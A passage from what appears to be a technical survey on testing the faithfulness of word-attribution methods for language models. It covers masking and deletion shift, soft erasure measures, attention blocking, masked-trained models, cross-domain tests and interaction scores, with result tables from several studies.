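Most of the editors' texts passed, but almost none of the texts with mask tokens did. The results in the deletion row may be the most troubling for ordinary faithfulness tests, because deleting the words that KernelSHAP chose produced unfamiliar text four times as often as deleting the words with the largest gradients. A deletion test would therefore compare the two methods on inputs that differ greatly in how unusual they are, and that difference could be mistaken for a difference in faithfulness.

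For the fine-tuned model, almost nothing exceeded the threshold. On SST-2, the highest figure for any kind of removal was 3.4%, and the figures for mask tokens were between 0 and 0.5%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to corrupted text. But they cite research by Chen and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning reduces the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such shifts. A model that has learned to output only sentiment labels may give all running text a low likelihood, so that adding a mask token makes little difference. The near-zero figures could therefore mean that the detector stopped working.

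The check also penalises some changes that any removal must cause. If "San" is missing from "flights to San Francisco", the model should give "Francisco" a lower probability, because "San" helps predict it. The likelihood therefore falls even if the model handles the gap sensibly. A mask token also has a low probability of its own, which can push a short sentence over the threshold however well the model predicts the rest.

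In a second comparison, the rankings of the attribution methods correlated well across all seven ways of removing words for the fine-tuned model, but only among the three editors for the instruction-tuned model. This would be expected if unfamiliar text distorted the rankings from the other four. But the editors were also trained in the same way and for the same goal, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to the model under study.

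The next table shows the mean percentage of tokens masked before the label changed, using the Pythia-1.4B editor. Lower is better. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%. AG News contains news articles on four topics.

| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruct | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruct | AG News, fine-tuned | AG News, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
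| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

Simple methods did best on the fine-tuned model, while KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random scores. Integrated gradients used only five steps along its path, which is a coarse approximation. On the instruction-tuned model the advantages shrank, and on AG News no method consistently beat random scores.

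These averages mostly reflect how often the editor succeeded. On SST-2, with the fine-tuned model, it changed the label for 67.5% of sentences when the words were chosen by gradient norm and 22.5% when they were chosen at random. Since failures count as 50%, the successful cases must have needed about 26% of the tokens in both conditions.

A more basic weakness is that the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. Suppose a method wrongly gives "saw" the top score in "I saw this superb film yesterday". An editor asked for a negative review can write "I hated this superb film yesterday", and the label may change. This would count in the method's favour, even though "saw" had no effect on the original prediction and replacing it with "watched" would have left the label unchanged. On-manifold values also fill gaps with words that suit the context, but those words aren't chosen to produce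 the opposite label. The test therefore measures how much rewriting certain positions can change the output, which is related to the importance of the original words but not the same.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a similar risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. Their tests also cover only classification, where the runner-up label is an obvious target.

### Removing part of each embedding

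Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of every word instead of all of some words. They use the attribution score $a_i$, scaled between 0 and 1, to decide how much of the embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ survives:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(a_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of random zeros and ones, one for each number in the embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If "superb" has a score of 0.9 and an embedding of 768 numbers, about 691 of them stay and the others become zero. If "slow" has a score of 0.2, about 154 stay. Soft sufficiency masks embeddings this way. Soft comprehensiveness replaces $a_i$ with $1-a_i$, so words with higher scores lose more of their embeddings.

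The soft measures use every score and need no cut-off, which is an advantage unrelated to distribution shift. Ordinary sufficiency treats all words above a cut-off alike, so two explanations that select the same five words get the same result even if they rank them differently.

Zhao and Aletras compared the measures by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure rates an explanation from a real attribution method above a random one for the same text. They tested five attribution methods on models from the BERT family. All the measures are normalised against the model's output for an all-zero input.

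| Measure | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on average, though not on every dataset. But a measure that chose between the two explanations by tossing a coin would score 0.5. Soft comprehensiveness is barely above that, and soft sufficiency is below it. (Ties count against a measure, so some scores below 0.5 may come from ties.)

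Low diagnosticity could also mean that the attributions were poor, since the calculation assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because integrated gradients, one of the five methods tested here, did no better than random scores in the counterfactual test.

Higher diagnosticity also does not show that the partly erased embeddings resemble the inputs the model was trained on. Like the points along the path of integrated gradients, an embedding with a random fifth of its numbers set to zero generally doesn't match any word. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values during training, might make a model more robust to such inputs, but that would need a separate test.

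### Keeping the same amount of text

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identify another problem with the soft measures. Attribution methods produce scores on different scales, and a method with high scores throughout keeps more of the text. The output then stays closer to the original, which raises the method's soft sufficiency even if its scores are uninformative.

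They demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDB reviews. The measures' versions for next-token models, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, compare the model's whole next-token probability distribution before and after the removal. Higher scores are better for both.

| Attribution method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
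| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first, and random scores came second, ahead of every established method. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with the similarities that determine attention. The order of the methods almost exactly follows the number of words kept. HETA's large lead in the previous section was also on Soft-NC, so it could partly reflect differences in how much text each method removed.

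Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The ranking is the same, but the first keeps 29% of the words on average and the second keeps 45%. With a target of 45%, the first method gets $\alpha = 1/2$, which turns its scores into exactly those of the second. After the correction, the two methods count as the same explanation. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

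This correction is meant to make the comparison fairer, not to make the inputs more familiar to the model. The inputs are less soft than those of Zhao and Aletras, who drop single numbers from an embedding. Huang and Chan either keep a token's whole embedding or set all of it to zero, so each perturbed text is an ordinary masked text with zero vectors in the gaps. Only the random choice of which tokens to mask is soft. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may still differ from natural text.

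Under the corrected sufficiency measure, every method beat random scores on average, for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B alike. The results for comprehensiveness were much less clear:

| Attribution method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| Saliency | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
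| Attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Value zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest average for all three models, but its lead on Mistral is only 0.003. It also had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose how many of the network's layers it should use for each dataset and model by comparing results on the same measures.

Its lead on the smaller Llama model comes from a single dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. Its average over the other four datasets is 0.55, slightly behind value zeroing and attention at 0.57. Every method scored above 1 on BoolQ, ranging from 1.56 to 2.40, including random scores at 1.89. Soft-NC divides the change in the output by the change that an input of zeros causes, so a score above 1 means that removing some of the words changes the output more than removing all of them. A gradual loss of information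 would not normally have this effect, so the model was probably reacting to the strangeness of the input.

Huang and Chan also ran the model with its attention weights fixed at their values for the intact text, so that zeroing words changed only the content that attention passes on. The scores on BoolQ then fell to between 0.57 and 0.70. Most of the extreme change therefore seems to depend on how the attention weights shift when some embeddings are zero. With fixed attention, Grad-ELLM also lost its lead on this model, averaging 0.500 against 0.532 for value zeroing. But fixing attention also puts the network in an unfamiliar state, because it combines attention weights from one text with the content of another.

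Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when the target $\pi$ was above about one half. They suggest that the model may need a lot of context to do the task, or that the methods rank the top words badly. Masking shift could contribute to the sufficiency result, because at low targets nearly all the text is missing. It explains the comprehensiveness result less easily, because there a higher target removes more of the important text, so most methods beat random scores on the more heavily damaged inputs.

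### Blocking attention to a word

Researchers can also block a transformer's access to a word while leaving it in the text. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the attention mask, which controls which tokens each position can draw on, so that no position can attend to the chosen word. The block has to cover the other words of the passage as well as the answer, because otherwise those words would pass on information from the chosen word. This method needs no filler, and the remaining words keep their positions.

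Lan and colleagues used it to evaluate their own attribution method, MACS (Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score). MACS takes the strongest attention each input token receives from any part of a layer and multiplies these values across layers, so a token scores high only if it receives strong attention in every layer. They tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, each with an answer that appears in a short passage.

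One test blocked up to 20% of the passage's tokens in two orders, starting with either the most influential or the least influential. After each step, it measured the word overlap between the new answer and the original with ROUGE-L. The final score is the difference between the average ROUGE-L scores for the two orders.

| Attribution method | Overlap, most influential blocked first | Overlap, least influential blocked first | Difference |
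|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |

AttnLRP passes relevance back from the output through the layers, attention rollout multiplies whole attention matrices together, and AtMan changes attention weights and measures the effect. MACS and AttnLRP scored the same to within the margins of error, which are about 0.02. Rollout and AtMan both did badly, so the test doesn't appear to favour methods based on attention, even though it is based on attention itself.

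Using both orders improves on measuring a single drop because both conditions block the same number of tokens, so any general effect of blocking should largely cancel out. The second column also shows that blocking alone did little damage, since MACS and AttnLRP both found tokens that could be blocked while leaving the answers about 93% intact.

However, this control blocks the tokens that matter least, and blocking important tokens might confuse the model in a way that blocking unimportant ones doesn't. The difference between the two orders would include that confusion. Lan and colleagues did not check whether blocked inputs were in-distribution. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's check, 51 to 81% of texts with blocked attention exceeded the threshold for the instruction-tuned model, depending on the dataset and the attribution method. Those figures may not apply here, because they come from a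 smaller model and from blocking up to half of the text. They also include the drop in likelihood that occurs whenever the model loses a real clue. Still, they show that leaving the words in place doesn't make the input familiar, since an ordinary next-token model is trained with all the earlier words in view.

One of the question-answering examples asks which country Normandy is in. If the model also learned the answer in training, blocking "France" in the passage may not change its output, even if the model read the answer from the passage when the word was visible.

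### Training the model for the test

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that no choice of removal method can solve the problem for a model that never trained for it. They define an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions for a stated family of interventions, such as replacing single words with a mask token:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance.
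- **Validity:** the model trained on the altered inputs, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

By this definition, gradients can fail on agreement, because they measure the effect of an infinitely small change, whereas users usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Methods such as SHAP fail on validity when they use zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks that the model never trained on.

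The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. For each training text, the training procedure for such models picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask token with probability $t$, and trains the model to recover the hidden tokens from the rest. The model therefore learns that a mask token means there is no information at that position. The attribution score for a word is the change in the output's logit when the mask token replaces that word.

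If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of hidden words is equally common in training. Shapley interactions also weight every context size equally, so such a model would train on the full range of mask sizes needed to compute them, whereas a next-token model trains on none of them.

Validity does not imply agreement. If the interventions are single removals, leave-one-out always meets the agreement condition, because each score is the measured effect of one removal. If the interventions also include removing two words at once, leave-one-out can fail the condition even for a model that trained on every masked version of the text. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the leave-one-out scores for "never" and "fails" predict a drop of 2.8 when both words are removed, but the actual drop is 0.7.

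Validity also depends on what the training covered. A model trained with gaps only in the text it was producing would not meet the condition for gaps in the user's question. As with masked fine-tuning, the model still has to generalise to the particular sets of gaps that an attribution method chooses.

Madsen and colleagues also want explanations to be comparable across training runs. Models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory attributions, and a shared mask token marks a missing word the same way in every model. Two runs could still rely on different words and get different scores, but the difference would then be more likely to reflect what each model learned.

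Their approach no longer looks limited to small classifiers. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then another 150 billion, and it came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from masks, because the models also differ in design and training. The approach also can't help explain an existing next-token model.

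### The dispute over mask tokens

Researchers still use masked text to explain such models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* computes AND interactions for 50 open-source language models and gives replacement with a mask token as an example of common practice. It treats these interactions as the inference patterns that the models use. Under Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, this interpretation would be valid only if training had prepared the models for the masked prompts.

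The calculation depends heavily on such prompts. For example, a multiple-choice question asking which animal does not lay eggs has nine words in the question and four in the options, inside a fixed template. These thirteen words can be masked in 8,192 ways. The AND interaction of "lay" and "eggs" uses only four of these masks, each hiding at least eleven words, so it depends entirely on the model's response to almost empty questions.

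The prompt-sensitivity paper argues that its interactions are faithful because together they reproduce the model's output exactly on every masked prompt, and the strongest 3 to 5% of them reproduce it closely. The exact match holds for any set of outputs, as an earlier section explained. The close match is more informative because it shows that a short list of interactions can summarise the model's behaviour on masked prompts. But it could hold even if that behaviour had little to do with how the model treats complete questions.

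Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that on SST-2, between 93 and 99.5% of texts with mask tokens exceeded the threshold for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, a higher share than with deletion or blocked attention. At least for this model, that directly supports Madsen and colleagues' claim that such inputs are out-of-distribution. The figures don't show how much the outputs degrade, because the mask token's own low probability raises the measured value. The claim would be too strong for BERT, which learned a meaning for the mask token in pretraining. How well a mask token works as a replacement therefore depends on the type of model, and results for one type don't transfer to the other.

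The answer affects how to read the paper's main finding. When small changes to a prompt's template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", left the model's final answer the same, 60 to 80% of the strong interactions still changed sign or at least doubled or halved in size. The paper interprets this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning. But if training never determined the outputs on nearly empty questions, a small change in the template could shift those outputs while hardly affecting those on complete questions.

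Unstable outputs on masked prompts could also help explain why interactions among many words were the most sensitive. An AND interaction of $s$ words adds and subtracts $2^s$ outputs. If a change of template shifts each output by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interaction typically shifts by about $2^{s/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for two words and $8\sigma$ for six. Larger groups would then look less stable even if the model processed them the same way as smaller ones.

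Comparing removal methods would help separate these explanations. If the same interactions changed under mask tokens, deletion and blocked attention, a quirk of the mask token would be an unlikely cause. A stricter test would repeat the template changes on a model like Steerling-8B, for which masked text is in-distribution. If its interactions were just as unstable, out-of-distribution input could hardly be the main cause.

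## Tests on text from another domain

Text with no gaps can also be unfamiliar to a model, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given a restaurant review. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that the usual faithfulness scores were often higher in a new domain than in the training domain. They had expected explanations to be less faithful in a new domain, because models are usually less accurate there.

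### Six sets of reviews

The experiments used two groups of three datasets. The first group contains SST (sentences from film reviews, about 17 words each), IMDB (whole film reviews, about 245 words) and Yelp (restaurant reviews, about 150 words), all labelled positive or negative. The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments, with "neutral" as a third label. BERT was fine-tuned on each dataset with five random seeds, then tested on that dataset's own test set and on those of the other two in the group. This gives six in-domain tests and twelve out-of-domain tests.

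Chrysostomou and Aletras scored the tokens with five methods: attention weights, scaled attention (the weights multiplied by their gradients), input times gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They used random scores as a baseline. They kept or removed the top 2, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness with Carton and colleagues' normalised versions, which divide each drop in confidence by the drop from the full text to an input of zeros. Higher is better for both.

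Twelve out-of-domain tests and five methods give 60 comparisons with the same model's in-domain score. Comprehensiveness was higher out of domain in 41 of them, but sufficiency was higher in only 21, so the surprising result is mainly about comprehensiveness.

### Random scores as a yardstick

Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading because the results for random scores increased too. The comprehensiveness of random scores was higher out of domain in ten of the twelve tests, although random scores explain the model no better in one domain than in another. The table shows comprehensiveness for the model trained on IMDB.

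| Attribution method | IMDB | SST | IMDB, divided by random | SST, divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scaled attention | 0.48 | 0.46 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepLift | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The result for integrated gradients rose from 0.24 to 0.33, but random scores rose by more, so the method's advantage over them shrank from 50% to 22%.

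Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats random scores, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. They don't specify whether to subtract the random score or divide by it. Applied to their rounded results, both corrections reverse the pattern for comprehensiveness:

| Measure | Higher out of domain, of 60 | After subtracting random | After dividing by random |
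|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 41 | 21 | 18 |
| Sufficiency | 21 | 21 | 26 |

The two corrections can give opposite results for the same case. When the model trained on Yelp is tested on SST, the advantage of integrated gradients over random scores grows from 0.04 to 0.05, but the ratio between them falls from 1.33 to 1.29. With differences this small, rounding alone could change some of the counts.

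There are at least two possible reasons for the rise in random comprehensiveness. Gaps in unfamiliar text may confuse the model more, so that removing any words changes its output more, or the normalisation may be responsible. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on a familiar review, 0.80 on an unfamiliar one and 0.50 on zeros. If removing some words lowers its confidence by 0.09 in both reviews, comprehensiveness is 0.09/0.45 = 0.20 for the first and 0.09/0.30 = 0.30 for the second. Both would also lower sufficiency, and random sufficiency fell in eight of the twelve tests. For a single text, dividing an explanation's comprehensiveness by random comprehensiveness cancels the shared denominator, which is an argument for dividing instead of subtracting.

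Text length might also matter, since 2% of an IMDB review is about five words and 2% of an SST sentence is less than one word. Comparing different models on the same test set removes this difference. Models trained on another domain had higher comprehensiveness than the model trained on the test set's domain in 39 of 60 comparisons, and in 19 after dividing by the random baseline. The pattern is nearly the same, so text length can't be the main cause.

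Random scores are still an imperfect baseline. If a model relies on many weak clues in unfamiliar text, removing random words removes real evidence, so a high random score partly reflects that loss. Correcting for the random score removes this real effect along with any confusion caused by the gaps.

Scaled attention beat random scores on both measures in all eighteen tests. Other methods sometimes failed to beat them. For example, when the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25, compared with 0.27 for random scores.

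Agreement between models from different domains was a poor guide to faithfulness. For each text, the comparison used one model trained in the text's domain and one trained elsewhere. The top 10% of tokens for the two models overlapped by 56 to 69% with integrated gradients, but by only 16 to 46% with scaled attention. Some disagreement is expected, because the models can rely on different words. In "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", scaled attention emphasised "delicious" for the grocery model, but "good" and "would recommend" for the two models trained on music-related products.

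### Models that select words before predicting

A select-then-predict model has an extractor that chooses some words and a classifier that receives only those words. Because the classifier trains on extracted words, short fragments are in-distribution for it, at least within its training domain. It also can't use words the extractor left out. However, the selection doesn't explain why the extractor chose those words.

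Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs. HardKuma trains both parts together, using LSTM networks. FRESH takes the top-scored words from an attribution method and trains a new BERT classifier on them. HardKuma's performance did not differ significantly from that of an LSTM trained on full text in nine of the twelve out-of-domain tests. For FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift, this was true in five of the twelve.

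These results are encouraging, but a non-significant difference over five runs is weak evidence that two models perform equally well. HardKuma trained on SST scored 65.7 on IMDB, against 71.9 for the full-text model, and the difference was not significant because HardKuma's standard deviation was 15.1. FRESH with scaled attention also did badly when trained on Yelp and tested on SST, scoring 59.3 against 86.8 for BERT on the full text.

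Faithfulness scores didn't reliably predict which attribution method would work best in FRESH. Chrysostomou and Aletras correlated FRESH performance with sufficiency and comprehensiveness and found only four significant correlations. Each correlation compared few attribution methods, so the test could have missed a real relationship.

### REGEX and the effect of training

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the same datasets, domain pairs and attribution methods to test REGEX, a way of training models so that their explanations are more faithful. It adds two kinds of training to ordinary fine-tuning:

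- **Robustness training:** it penalises large changes in the output after small changes to the word embeddings, and also penalises large gradients.
- **Explanation-guided training:** it computes integrated gradients, masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores, and trains the model's attention on both the full and the masked text to match those gradients.

Li and colleagues conclude that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were higher in domain than out of domain, except for models trained on Yelp. Their figures support this for sufficiency much better than for comprehensiveness. The next table compares REGEX with the ordinary models of Chrysostomou and Aletras on eleven of the twelve pairs, omitting groceries to digital music.

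| Result | Ordinary models | REGEX models |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency higher out of domain, of 55 | 19 | 15 |
| Comprehensiveness higher out of domain, of 55 | 40 | 29 |
| Comprehensiveness divided by random higher out of domain, of 55 | 14 | 30 |
| Average random comprehensiveness, in domain | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average random comprehensiveness, out of domain | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The two studies' results therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. In both, sufficiency was usually lower out of domain, and comprehensiveness was higher in more than half of the comparisons. The clearest difference is in the random scores, which hardly rose for REGEX. Relative to random scores, comprehensiveness was usually lower out of domain for ordinary models but not for REGEX models.

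The architecture and the measures are unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies used BERT-base and defined the measures in almost the same way. The cut-offs differ slightly. Li and colleagues list 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, yet the ordinary-model scores they print for comparison are identical to those Chrysostomou and Aletras obtained with other cut-offs. This mismatch makes small differences between the two sets of scores unreliable, but it doesn't affect comparisons between domains within either study.

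Training is the most likely cause, although REGEX changes several parts of it at once. Li and colleagues measured the separate effects of these changes only on SST, with models trained on SST. DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.52 with the full method, 0.44 without explanation-guided training and 0.17 without robustness training, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model. Most of the gain therefore depended on robustness training. Explanation-guided training alone, including its masking, did not beat ordinary fine-tuning. REGEX also did not improve every score, as the comprehensiveness of attention weights fell from 0.31 to 0.14 in domain on the grocery reviews.

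### A design that separates domain shift from masking shift

Both studies mask words in the reviews from the unfamiliar domain, so neither can measure the effect of domain shift alone. Masking may do more damage when the subject is also new to the model.

A two-by-two experiment could separate these effects by varying the test domain and the training independently. The table shows which shifts affect a model trained on film reviews in each condition.

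| Training | Masked film reviews | Masked restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Intact film reviews only | masking shift | masking shift and domain shift |
| Intact and masked film reviews | neither | domain shift |

In an invented example, random comprehensiveness rises from 0.15 to 0.25 across the first row and from 0.10 to 0.12 across the second. The rise is 0.10 without masked training and 0.02 with it, so most of the first rise depended on the model's unfamiliarity with gaps. If both rows rose by 0.10, the cause would more likely be the new domain, or the smaller denominator that comes with lower confidence. Researchers could check whether the denominator is responsible by also reporting the raw changes in confidence. Making the same comparison for each attribution method, relative to random scores, would show whether its explanations become less faithful in the new domain.

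Hase and colleagues' experiments on training with masked text compared the two conditions in the left column. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared the two in the top row. REGEX matches the bottom row only approximately, because it masks only a few words, the least important ones, and adds robustness training.

Even a proper version of the bottom row might not remove masking shift completely. A model trained on masked film reviews has never seen a masked restaurant review, so it meets the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues proposed with Steerling-8B only if its training generalises to restaurant reviews. A third row could test this with a model that is also trained to fill gaps in restaurant reviews, without their sentiment labels. This training would also make restaurant text more familiar to the model, so it would reduce domain shift as well as masking shift.

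Because masked training can also change which words a model relies on, the main comparison should be between domains within each row. Repeating the experiment with the domains swapped would help balance differences in text length and difficulty.

### Changes over time and newer language models

Text can also be out of distribution because it comes from a different period than the training data. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on such text across six classification tasks. Faithfulness went up for some methods and down for others, and an attention-based method was the most stable. Select-then-predict models lost only a little performance.

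*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed explanations through four successive time periods. The study is more general and isn't evidence about language models in particular. The explanations' fidelity declined slightly for every type of model. Explanations from an older model still captured much of what drove a newer model's decisions, but fresh explanations captured more. This gap stayed roughly constant and didn't grow with each period.

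For current language models, it is harder to say what counts as another domain, because a model trained on much of the web was probably trained on reviews of films, restaurants and guitars. Fine-tuning gives a clearer boundary, but only for the task the model was fine-tuned on.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) extends the comparison with random token sets to seven language models, most of them recent, with up to eight billion parameters. For each text, they keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest and compare the result with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. They remove the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate a label.

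With deletion, explanations had a win rate below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method. Sixteen of the 18 were between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were only slightly worse than random. The removal method sometimes changed the win rate substantially. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. A change in score between two domains could therefore depend partly on how each kind of text responds to the removal method.

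Basu and Chakraborty compared results across languages, which is close to a cross-domain test, although they didn't train models in one domain and test them in another. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mostly on English, had win rates of 56 to 61% on English film-review sentences with deletion. Its win rate was 15.8% on French reviews and 37.6% on English sentences translated into French. The gap between the two French results shows that a dataset's content can matter as well as its language. GPT-2 also had a win rate of 65.4% on Hindi reviews, so a language's unfamiliarity doesn't predict the result.

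### Interactions between captions and images

All of these studies score single features. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) measures interactions under something close to domain shift, though between words and parts of images. A CLIP model has an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$, which each produce a list of numbers. Its similarity score for an image $a$ and a caption $b$ is the dot product of the two lists, $f(a,b)=g(a)^\top h(b)$.

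The method starts from the four-term interaction formula, with the whole image and the whole caption as the two features:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b).$$

Here $r_a$ is a black image and $r_b$ is a sequence of padding tokens, which carry no text. As in integrated gradients, Moeller and colleagues follow a straight line from each reference to the real input. Because each encoder processes its input separately, the calculation splits into one average of gradients for each encoder. Multiplying these averages gives a score for every pair of a word and an image patch, and in exact arithmetic the scores sum to the interaction above. In practice, Moeller and colleagues compute the scores at a hidden layer of each encoder, which takes less compute, but the scores then correspond less strictly to individual words and patches.

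The test for domain effects measured how much of the positive attribution for an object mentioned in the caption fell inside the box that people had drawn around that object in the image. The measurement was repeated after the models were fine-tuned on captions and images from the same dataset, without being taught where the objects were. The table gives the median percentage inside the box for OpenAI's CLIP and for an open version trained on the LAION collection of web images.

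| Model | Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Coco | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| OpenAI | Flickr30k | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | Coco | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| LAION | Flickr30k | 38.2 | 54.6 |

Moeller and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the original models generalise poorly beyond their training domain. Agreement with human-drawn boxes measures plausibility, so the gains don't show that the interaction scores became more faithful. In about half of the worst cases, the image showed a scene such as a baseball field or a bathroom, where certain objects usually appear together. If a model matches "baseball bat" to an image partly by recognising the field, attribution outside the bat's box correctly describes the model's behaviour.

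In another test, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. This leaves an ordinary sentence with no gaps, and the test doesn't use human boxes as the measure of success. In 100 hand-checked pairs from Coco, the similarity score fell in 95.2% of cases, and the interaction between the object word and the original object's box also fell in 95.2%. On a second set with automatically generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%. This suggests that the interactions usually respond in the right direction, but Moeller and colleagues don't use the test to compare models before and after fine-tuning.

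A similar experiment on text could use a model trained on film reviews to measure the interaction between "never" and "fails" in film reviews and in restaurant reviews, and compare it with the interaction between random pairs of words from the same texts. Testing many word pairs would show whether those that interact strongly in the training texts also do so in new texts from the same domain and in texts from another domain. The experiment would need both rows of the two-by-two design, because every interaction score depends on the model's output when both words are missing from the input.

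## Tests of interaction methods where the right answer is known

A method's score for how strongly "never" and "fails" interact inside a trained sentiment model is hard to check, because nobody has an independent measure of the interaction. Some researchers therefore write a function, or train a model on a task with one known rule, and test which methods find the features that interact. Masking shift can explain a method's failure on the trained model but not on the written function.

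### Archipelago and its two contexts

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced Archipelago, which first detects pairs that interact and then scores groups of features. Its detector, ArchDetect, applies the four-term interaction formula to a pair in only two contexts, one with all the other features present and one with all of them replaced by a baseline. It squares the two results and averages them. Apart from a scaling factor, the strength of a pair is

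$$\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(\text{all others})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(\text{none})\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

ArchDetect squares interactions, so those of opposite sign don't cancel. In the spam filter that requires two of three warning words, the Shapley interaction of a pair is zero, but ArchDetect gives 1. Because of the squaring, its score doesn't show whether a pair's interaction is positive or negative.

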